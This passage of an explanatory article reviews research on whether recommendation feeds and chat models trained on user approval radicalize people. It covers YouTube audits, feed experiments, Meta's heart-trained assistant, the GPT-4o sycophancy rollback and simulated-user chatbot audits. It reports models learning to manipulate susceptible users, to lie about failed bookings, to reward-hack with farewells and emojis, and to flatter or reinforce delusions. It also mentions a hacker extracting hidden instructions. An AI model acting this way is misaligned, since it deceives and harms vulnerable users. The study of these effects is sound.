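The two conditions about subscriptions exclude most moves to a more extreme type of channel. They are there because a subscriber has already asked for the content, but an earlier recommendation may have led to the subscription. Suppose YouTube introduced someone to an alternative channel in March and they subscribed in April. If YouTube recommended ten more alternative channels in July, clicks on those recommendations would not count. Chen and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound, partly because the people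 most likely to follow such recommendations may have subscribed before the 2019 changes.

In 2020, 41% of the recommendations YouTube showed beside extremist videos were for other extremist channels. Such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream news and ordinary videos. YouTube therefore often recommended more extremist content to people already watching it, but seldom led new viewers to it.

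### Real accounts, with and without choice

To separate the effects of users' choices from those of YouTube's recommendations, Brown and colleagues had 1,639 American YouTube users log in to their own accounts in fall 2020. These accounts had real viewing histories, which automated accounts can only imitate. Each participant started from one of 24 videos and clicked through a series of recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to choose the recommended video that interested them most, and others to follow a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second one.

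Republicans and non-Republicans who followed the same rules did not receive different recommendations, which suggests that YouTube was not sorting people by politics on its own. Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations only when participants could choose. The 2026 paper therefore attributes these mild echo chambers mainly to users, whereas Brown and colleagues wrote in the 2022 version that the algorithm was pushing people into them.

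The algorithm did produce rabbit holes in the mild sense. Whether or not participants could choose, the political slant of the current video strongly predicted the slant of the next recommendations. Only about the last two videos had much influence, so a viewer could probably change the recommendations by picking a couple of different videos. The homepage may be slower to change, as the audits found.

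The team found no radicalization pathway on average. As people kept clicking, the range of recommendations narrowed toward moderately conservative videos for Democrats and Republicans alike. The recommendations therefore steered liberals, but not toward more extreme versions of their own views.

These results come from a single session with volunteers. The researchers assigned the first video, so they didn't test whether a participant's own homepage would have offered a more extreme starting point.

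### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

None of these studies measured whether recommendations change people's opinions. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants in the United States. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

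In the first three experiments, participants watched a starting video and then repeatedly chose from four recommendations, for up to five videos in all. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched in the "slanted" condition, and two did in the "balanced" condition. People with clear views started with a video they were likely to agree with, while moderates got a liberal or conservative one at random. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average and answered questions about the policy a week before and right after watching.

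Compared with balanced recommendations, slanted ones lowered the liberal share of the videos conservatives chose by 12 percentage points and raised the liberal share of the videos liberals chose by 6. Random clicking would have produced a difference of about 12 points.

Opinions, scored from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), barely moved, and most of the effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the two minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right.

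The experiments were large enough to reliably detect average effects of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. Among moderates who got slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one, so the videos could persuade people.

To test the effect of escalation itself, the fourth experiment showed participants a fixed series of minimum-wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalating series had no detectable effect on opinions beyond that of the constant one. In the data Liu and colleagues collected from YouTube, recommendations did not escalate, and those that followed extreme videos tended to be slightly more moderate.

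These results are strong evidence against the idea that a half-hour of one-sided recommendations radicalizes ordinary viewers. They are less informative about the material that worries critics most. The researchers avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine skepticism for ethical reasons, and even an extreme video about the minimum wage is on a milder subject. The recommendations also came from YouTube's public data and did not adapt to each participant's history.

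### Turning a feed's algorithm off and on

Experiments on working platforms can last longer. During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics to change the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues reported the effects of replacing the usual ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. According to the journalist Mathew Ingram, the study used data from more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram.

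People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but on both platforms they saw more political content (about 15% more on Facebook) and more content from untrustworthy sources (about 69% more on Facebook). The researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes over up to three months.

A companion trial changed how much content Facebook users saw from sources that shared their politics, and it had no detectable effect on polarization either. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, wrote that the results show the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarization.

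The chronological-feed trial measured the effects of taking an algorithm away from people who were used to it, which may differ from the effects of introducing one. Suppose an algorithmic feed shows a casual jogger posts by ultramarathon runners, and the jogger follows ten of them. Switching to a chronological feed leaves those ten accounts in place, so the jogger's interests may hardly change. An experiment would then show no effect from turning off the algorithm, even though the jogger discovered ultramarathons through it.

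Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching both to and from the algorithmic feed. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed.

Turning the algorithm off did not significantly change political attitudes, much as in the Meta trial, but turning it on did. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the policy and news questions shifted 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative views.

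The researchers found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media. People given the algorithm began following conservative activists and kept following such accounts after it was turned off. This helps explain why turning it off did so little, and it makes the Meta result weaker evidence that feeds have no political effect.

The experiment is good evidence that a feed can cause a lasting preference shift, but it didn't test for escalation. Neither party loyalty nor hostility toward the other party (*affective polarization*) changed significantly. The effect of turning the algorithm on comes from only about 1,200 people, who had all previously used the chronological feed instead of X's default. They may respond to an algorithm differently from most users.

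### Ranking by engagement, stated preference or hostility

A feed can change people's opinions without giving them what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted to see in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they collected the top ten tweets from each of 806 users' algorithmic feeds and the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet without being told which feed it came from.

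The tweets Twitter selected expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. Users felt worse about that side after reading the selected tweets. They rated the selected tweets slightly higher overall (0.06), but they rated the political ones lower than political tweets from the chronological feed (−0.18).

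The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's selection, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

This third feed is the closest of these experiments to turn-level approval, because people judge one item at a time and the system favors what they approve of. Asking people what they want seems to remove much of the anger that engagement ranking promotes, but also to keep or even strengthen the feed's tendency to show them views they already hold. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

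#### Moving hostile posts down the feed

The study measured feelings immediately after each tweet. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) looked for effects over a week. Their browser extension reordered volunteers' X feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign, without X's involvement. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. These posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds on average.

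The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. Then, for a week, it moved flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added flagged posts to others'. In total, 1,256 people finished the study. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term change in American partisan feeling.

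The exact sizes are uncertain, since the confidence interval for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 and the interval for the second is similarly wide. The effects were also oddly similar, given that one group's exposure to these posts fell by 91% while the other's rose by only 23%. A few extra hostile posts may matter more than the removal of many, or the estimates may just be imprecise.

The 2024 version reports no significant change in time spent on X or in likes. But *The Decoder's article on how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, covering the later published version, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. If the later result is right, a company that ranks by engagement has a reason not to make its feeds less hostile.

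A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain argued that the study helps explain why earlier trials had conflicting results. In the researcher's view, changing how much people see from each political side often does little, but changing how much hostility they see has a measurable effect. The researcher also cautioned against generalizing from the study, because it took place during a heated campaign and its participants' feeds were already full of politics.

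### Average effects and susceptible minorities

Most results in these experiments are averages, and very different changes can produce the same average. In the gun-control experiment, the data were consistent with slanted recommendations moving conservatives by an average of up to 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. An average of 0.04 could mean that everyone moved by 0.04. It could also mean that most people stayed put while 16% moved one step on every five-point question, or while 8% moved half the length of the scale.

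A smaller group could go unnoticed. Suppose 1% of viewers are susceptible, and slanted recommendations move each of them by half the scale. The average effect is then 0.005, but the experiments could reliably detect only effects of 0.02 or more. In the largest experiment, about 450 conservatives would have received slanted recommendations, and four or five of them would be susceptible.

More participants would help, but precision grows only with the square root of the sample size. An experiment that can detect an effect of 0.02 with 2,700 people would need 16 times as many, or about 43,000, to detect one of 0.005. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough people even for their studies, and suspect they were near the limit of how many they could recruit for experiments that take this much of a participant's time.

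Short trials could also miss small effects that add up over time. If each session moved a viewer by 0.002 in the same direction, no experiment here would detect it, but a hundred sessions would move them by 0.2. We don't know whether such effects accumulate. In Piccardi and colleagues' trial, the changes in anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling had disappeared by the final survey, but in Gauthier and colleagues' trial, the accounts people had followed stayed in their feeds.

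#### What defenders and critics make of the gap

Some commentators think the research has settled the matter. Noah Smith, of the blog Noahpinion, argued in *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic* that the fear of YouTube resembled earlier fears about rock music, video games and Dungeons & Dragons. The best argument from YouTube's defenders is that critics originally claimed much more than harm to a few people. Tufekci wrote of a system that might be radicalizing billions, and an effect on that scale should show up in averages. Hosseinmardi and colleagues add that on a platform with almost two billion users, one can find examples of almost any behavior, so vivid stories of radicalized individuals don't establish a systematic problem.

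Critics respond that rare events still affect many people on a platform this large. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 1.0% of participants followed a recommendation to an extremist channel under the strict four-part rule. Among roughly 260 million American adults, 1% would be 2.6 million people in less than half a year. Watching one such video does not amount to being radicalized, but even if only one in a thousand of those people later adopted the channel's views, that would be 2,600 people.

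The defenders are right that recommendations don't cause mass radicalization, at least on YouTube since 2019. But if 0.6% of people do 80% of the extremist viewing, researchers should study that group rather than the average viewer. Limiting the critics' claim to a small susceptible group makes it harder to disprove, since they can always propose a group too small for the latest experiment to detect. They can avoid this problem by saying in advance who is susceptible.

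Experiments have barely tested that version of the claim so far. Liu and colleagues looked for stronger effects by age, education, political interest and YouTube use, and found none. They did not report a comparison by hostile sexism, which predicted extremist viewing in Chen and colleagues' data. An experiment that recruited only people with high hostile sexism scores would need far fewer participants, because people unlikely to respond would no longer dilute the average effect. Showing them extremist videos would be hard to justify, but researchers could remove such videos from the feeds of volunteers who already get them, much as Piccardi and colleagues did with hostile posts.

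Even that experiment would miss any effect of ranking on what people post. If a platform rewards angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, and those posts also reach users with a chronological feed. Randomly assigning individual users to different feeds then understates the algorithm's total effect, because both groups draw on a supply of posts that the algorithm has changed. Milli and colleagues make this criticism of the Meta trial and acknowledge that it applies to their own study. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) also treats extremism as a product of both what people watch and what platforms encourage creators to make.

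## What happened when chat models were trained on user signals

In theory, training on approval can make a chat model more agreeable, and agreement can compound from one turn to the next. Several teams have trained models on real or simulated user reactions and reported how the models changed. These are the most direct tests of what the training does, but the teams mostly measured reactions to single replies or how much people used a product, neither of which shows whether a conversation escalated.

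### A warning from simulated users

By 2024, companies were becoming interested in training chat models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their own users, which cost nothing to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested how this could go wrong. They used *simulated users*, language models that play the human side of a conversation, because using real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

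The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had trained to avoid harmful replies. In each round, the model talked to many simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to write more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, and began another round with the updated model. They continued until the ratings stopped improving.

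Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and theft when users wanted a therapist-like chatbot to support a harmful urge. It told users who didn't know the booking tool had failed that their tickets were booked. It also left out the risks when users were undecided about trying something harmful, and agreed with extreme political views when users asked slanted political questions.

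The simulated users rewarded such replies because the researchers had set them up to do so. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy conversations, since many real people would rather hear a hard truth, so they repeated that part with two groups of users. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behavior, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage their harmful urges, while still giving nearly everyone else good advice.

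A hypothetical example shows why a model can learn to target gameable users even if they are only 2% of all users. Suppose 80% of ordinary users and 20% of gameable users give sound advice a thumbs-up, while 10% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable users give encouragement a thumbs-up. A model that gives everyone sound advice has an approval rate of 78.8%. Encouraging everyone would lower the rate to 11.6%, but encouraging only the gameable users would raise it to 80.2%. A model that can tell the groups apart therefore gets more approval by treating them differently, however small the gameable group is.

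Experiments on feeds could easily miss harm to a small group, and so could the usual tests of chat models. Williams and colleagues ran standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language on the model trained with 2% gameable users, and it scored no differently from the original model.

The attempted remedies worked poorly. Adding examples of safe behavior to the training data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

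The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the study could not measure escalation. Williams and colleagues also tried training with horizons of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and produced no clear increase in harm. Their results are good evidence that a model trained this way will learn to find and exploit susceptible users if there are any and it can recognize them, but they don't show how many real users are susceptible.

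Within a year, OpenAI and Meta had both published accounts of training chat models on the reactions of real people.

### Hearts on Meta's assistant

Meta's test was the better controlled of the two. Han and colleagues used their heart-reaction predictor to train three versions of a Llama 3 chat model. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. The team then ran an *A/B test*, randomly assigning users of Meta's assistant to one of the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

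| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Replies that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive version 28% more, or about 1,097 and 1,280 hearts per million replies compared with 1,000. The smaller increase was only just statistically significant. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so both estimates are probably less certain than they look.

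The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on annotators' choices. The baseline version scored 0.25 higher than the aggressive version, which under the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to annotators preferring the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, and suggest that training harder for hearts left less room to improve helpfulness. Hearts conflicted more directly with safety. People seldom put a heart on a refusal, so the model that predicted hearts gave low scores even to justified refusals.

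The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, though the replies did not get longer. The model also started saying goodbye. People often leave a heart as they finish a chat, and messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as the average message to get one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye several turns in a row, including to a user who was typing gibberish.

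Han and colleagues call this *reward hacking*, meaning that the model learned to raise its score without giving better replies. But the farewells can account for only a small part of the increase in hearts. The aggressive version included "bye" in about 21,000 more replies per million than the baseline did. If each of these was twice as likely as an average reply to get a heart, they would have added about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. The warmer tone probably accounts for much more.

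In this case, training on approval rewarded warm endings rather than longer chats. Both heart-trained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. A chatbot that steers conversations toward an end is poorly suited to leading users down a rabbit hole, but it might still leave a false belief in place. For example, a runner with a bad knee who is told "Enjoy your run!" might close the app still believing it is safe to run.

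Before training, Han and colleagues checked which reactions correlated with *retention*, defined as being active at some point between 8 and 14 days after first using the assistant. When the share of replies a user had marked with a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. This doesn't show that training for hearts improves retention, because people who like the assistant may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return. The A/B test could have shown whether it does, but its published results cover only the reactions.

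The team did not report whether the versions trained on hearts agreed with more false claims or whether conversations escalated. These versions may have agreed with more false claims, since the model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

### Engagement with Meta's AI characters

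Meta also lets people create and chat with AI characters on its social apps. Nie and colleagues went through 15 versions of the underlying model to make these characters more engaging. Eight came after the public launch in July 2024.

Their training is close to pure per-turn preference optimization, since the model learns only to improve the next reply in past conversations. The project is only partly a test of training on user signals, because most of the reward came from annotators, who had compared replies by how engaging they were. The team also built models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

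To decide whether a new version was an improvement, Nie and colleagues ran A/B tests lasting seven days and looked at two measures:

- *Engagement breadth* is roughly the average share of days on which a person used the product. Someone who chats on two days of the week counts as 2/7.
- *Engagement depth* is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all.

Seven of the eight versions released after the launch did better than the model they were tested against. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the gains came from pictures rather than better replies. Letting users ask the characters for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%, and having the characters send pictures unprompted contributed to a further gain of 2.1%.

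A separate A/B test compared two models. One was trained on users' recent conversations with the latest version, and the other on conversations with older versions. Engagement depth was 10.6% higher for the first model, so retraining on recent conversations is worth a lot to the company. It also creates a loop much like the one on feeds, in which each version learns from conversations that the previous version helped to shape. We can't tell from this result whether those conversations became more extreme from one version to the next.

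#### The failure of version 12

Version 12, the exception among the eight, left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues also used reward models to compare each version with the one before. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% according to the reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7% according to the one trained on conversations with Meta's own testers and contractors. It also used far more emojis than earlier versions.

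The team concluded that it had pushed the training too far and that the model was writing replies that the reward model scored highly but real people didn't like. It has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. This makes runaway optimization seem less likely, since a company that wants engagement has a reason to stop when the reward model goes wrong. But the A/B test caught the problem only because people used the product less, so it would have missed a fault that made them use it more.

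#### Why Meta stopped short of training directly on user signals

Nie and colleagues decided that their predictions of user behavior were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. They cite version 12 and four biases:

1. People often don't react to a clarifying question but give a thumbs-up to the answer that follows. A model trained on thumbs would learn to write a long answer instead of asking the runner where the knee hurts.
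2. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when compliments and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues think this leads to sycophancy of the kind seen in ChatGPT.
3. Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, such as making images. The prediction model can do well by recognizing the kind of conversation, without judging the reply.
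4. The user's mood in earlier turns affects the prediction, so a reply may get a high score because the conversation was already going well.

They kept two of the signals, thumbs-up and continuing the chat, but only to help choose among several candidate replies. They then trained the model on the chosen replies.

Another problem is that removing a bias from the reward model may not remove it from the chat model. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it could not reward them directly, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the chat model was copying the style of earlier turns and that training amplified this copying. Alternatively, the reward model may have favored cheerful wording, which tends to come with emojis.

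The emoji test counted emojis across training rather than within a conversation, and the team's other measures of style also concerned single replies. Between the first and last versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that sounded preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. Neither these results nor the gains in depth, which reflect only the amount of use, measure escalation.

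### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on the night of April 27 to reduce the flattery, and began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

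OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on rolling back the GPT‑4o update, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

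OpenAI didn't publish how it weighted the signals, but an example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1.0 and a flattering reply 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 1.0.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on thumbs | Score of correction | Score of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.80 |

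Flattery would become more common well before it scored higher than non-flattering responses, because training suppresses it less as the gap between their scores narrows. This fits the covariance theorem, in which the relation between agreement and reward determines whether training increases agreement.

#### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI had compared the update with the existing model in a small A/B test, using thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

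Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, reported that since early 2023 OpenAI had tracked how often people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the share who came back each day or week had become an important measure. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and tested a handful on users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going.

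OpenAI's spokesperson told the reporters that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. They often do, and a chatbot that gave bad answers would presumably lose users. But people also return to a chatbot that flatters them, and return visits alone can't show which reason brought them back.

The return visits also complicate OpenAI's first explanation. If the only problem had been that thumbs ratings are short-term, a measure covering several days should have counted against HH, but it counted in HH's favor. As in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, selecting among myopic systems can favor effects whose benefits come later. Choosing among a handful of versions is a much weaker influence than training because engineers can only pick from what they have already made, but they can still pick the version that flatters people the most.

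OpenAI's HH was eager to keep talking, but Meta's model, trained on heart reactions, asked fewer follow-up questions and said goodbye too early. Both companies trained on approval of single replies, so this kind of training does not necessarily produce a preference for long conversations. The difference may come from when people press the feedback button, or from OpenAI's use of return visits to choose the final version.

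#### Other possible causes

OpenAI described the thumbs signal as one of several causes, and later reporting suggested another. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got the updated model to reveal its hidden instructions, which reportedly told it to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of the conversation. If so, some of the flattery came from an instruction that OpenAI could simply delete. The model improved after OpenAI changed the instructions that Sunday, which is consistent with this explanation, but new instructions can also suppress behavior that came from training.

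ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better, and OpenAI had also been training on these choices. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that a shift toward user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They wrote that the company collected millions of these comparisons a day and called the method "local user preference optimization". The word "local" suggests a narrow objective. Versions trained heavily this way improved little on tests of science or reasoning but did very well with users. Some staff had warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

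The rollback didn't end the problem. OpenAI returned to a late March version called GG, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he and other executives had already received puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. So the April update can't have been the only cause, and comparing ChatGPT before and after the rollback would understate the effect of training on user signals.

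Neither of OpenAI's statements includes a measurement of escalation. Most of the public complaints were about replies that were obviously too flattering. A reply that goes only slightly further than the last one would be harder to notice, both for users and for staff briefly testing a new model.

#### What OpenAI did next

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with people, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

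Schechner and colleagues report that in December, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this kind of training and could now benefit from it. One person who had worked on GPT-4o described its effect on the number of daily users as a "wow" bump. This recollection is not a published result, but it helps explain why the company returned to a method it had publicly blamed for a failure.

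Some people were still attached to GPT-4o when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026. About 0.1% of ChatGPT users were still choosing it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be around 100,000 people. Some of them protested against the decision. They could have used other models, so they clearly preferred GPT-4o in the sense used in preference training, but their protests don't show whether it was good for them.

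In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). If OpenAI assigned people to HH at random in its April 2025 A/B test, as is standard, researchers could use the data to compare their conversations with those of people who kept the old model. This could show whether HH made conversations escalate more often.

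## Audits of chatbots with simulated users

Researchers outside AI companies rarely see such data, but they can open an account, talk to a chatbot and record its replies. This is the chat version of a sock-puppet audit. A language model or a human tester plays the user, and a grader scores each of the chatbot's replies to see whether later ones are worse than earlier ones. For example, a simulated runner might begin by asking whether knee pain is normal and be convinced by the twentieth turn that the pain is a secret message.

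A simulated user usually has to write each message in response to the chatbot's last reply, so it also affects where the conversation goes, whereas a sock puppet on YouTube can follow a fixed rule. If the replies get worse over twenty turns, the chatbot may be steering the user, or it may be treating increasingly strange messages the same way it treated the first. Most of these audits can't fully distinguish between these explanations.

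### Spiral-Bench and its suggestible user

Sam Paech's *Spiral-Bench* (2025) tests how a chatbot responds to a highly suggestible simulated user in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. The open model Kimi K2 plays the user, whom The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes as a "seeker" who is easily influenced and quick to trust. The conversations start from topics such as mania, conspiracy theories, AI consciousness and the user's own scientific theory. GPT-5 grades every reply for protective behavior, such as pushback, and for risky behavior, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

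The first results, from summer 2025, differed widely between models. The Decoder reported scores above 86 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, and 22.4 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 graded its own replies, which may have raised its score.

The results also depend on who the simulated user is. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), by Tim Hua, reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with Hua's own set of simulated users. Hua concluded that the model was vulnerable to the seeker specifically. A ranking based on one character may therefore not hold for another. The blog post *AI Craziness Notes* also calls for more varied personas and topics, and criticizes Spiral-Bench for counting any claim of AI consciousness as risky. A chatbot that tells a user they have awakened it is plainly a problem, but whether language models in general are conscious is an open question.

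### The chat window and the API

Paech's test reaches each chatbot through its API, which lets software send messages directly to the model. Ordinary users type into a website or app, where the company may add hidden instructions and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, compared API access with these user interfaces. The team included Paech and Zeynep Tufekci, whose 2018 essay helped start the argument about YouTube.

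They took 14 of Spiral-Bench's opening messages and used each one with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and in the chat window. That made 56 conversations of 20 turns. For the chat window, research assistants copied every message by hand between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT. Two assistants and GPT-5 then graded each reply for eight behaviors:

- four protective ones: pushback, de-escalation, redirection to a safer topic and referral to outside help
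- four harmful ones: sycophancy, escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice.

Each instance got a strength from 1 to 3, and the researchers averaged these strengths per turn.

Human graders found about three times as much harmful behavior from GPT-4o as from GPT-5 in the chat window, which supports Spiral-Bench's ranking of the two. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn, and it flattered the user more often than it pushed back. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the chat window, where it referred the user to help 40 times as often. GPT-5's gap was smaller, and it did worse in the chat window, so no simple correction would turn API results into an estimate of what users see.

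#### Trends within a conversation

The two models referred users to help about equally often in the chat window, but at different times. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. Someone whose delusion worsened over an evening would get fewer referrals from GPT-4o as they needed them more. A test that reported only total referrals would not show this difference.

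A chatbot's safety can improve or worsen over a conversation. 404 Media reported on researchers who tested five models with a simulated user showing signs of delusion. The safer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, became more cautious as the conversation went on. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did worst on safety.

Escalation was also uneven. GPT-5's escalation score in the chat window averaged 0.28 per turn, with a standard deviation of 0.44 across conversations. Since the score can't be negative, a spread that wide means a few conversations escalated a lot while most escalated little. Each model and channel had only 14 conversations, so those few may depend heavily on the choice of opening messages.

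#### Unstable models and graders

Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests in early October 2025 and compared the results with Paech's from mid-August on the same 14 openings. GPT-4o's results had hardly changed. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as protective behavior in August, but the ratio was roughly reversed in October. A change in the simulated user or the grader should have affected both models, so OpenAI had probably changed GPT-5 without changing its name. An audit may therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the product looks the same.

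The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation between their scores of 0.41 for individual behaviors and 0.52 for the overall measures, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each agreed more with GPT-5 than with the other. The main comparisons came out the same whichever grader the researchers used, so the disagreement is unlikely to have caused the large differences between models. It is a bigger problem for the curves that trace a single behavior turn by turn.

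### Conversations about extremism

Critics of YouTube worried more about extremism than about the kind of delusion that the seeker in Spiral-Bench drifts toward. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, used human testers to test chatbots for extremism. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), by Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, covers ten systems: six general-purpose chatbots, three companion apps that offer simulated friendship, and Arya, a chatbot from the fringe social network Gab.

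The testers talked about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. On each topic they played someone curious, someone already committed to extremist views, and someone considering harmful action. Two analysts held a conversation of ten prompts with each system for every combination of topic and role, which produced 180 conversations and 1,800 replies. They scored each reply from 1, for no risk, to 5, for encouraging or enabling harm. A score of 4 meant that the reply clearly reinforced a harmful belief.

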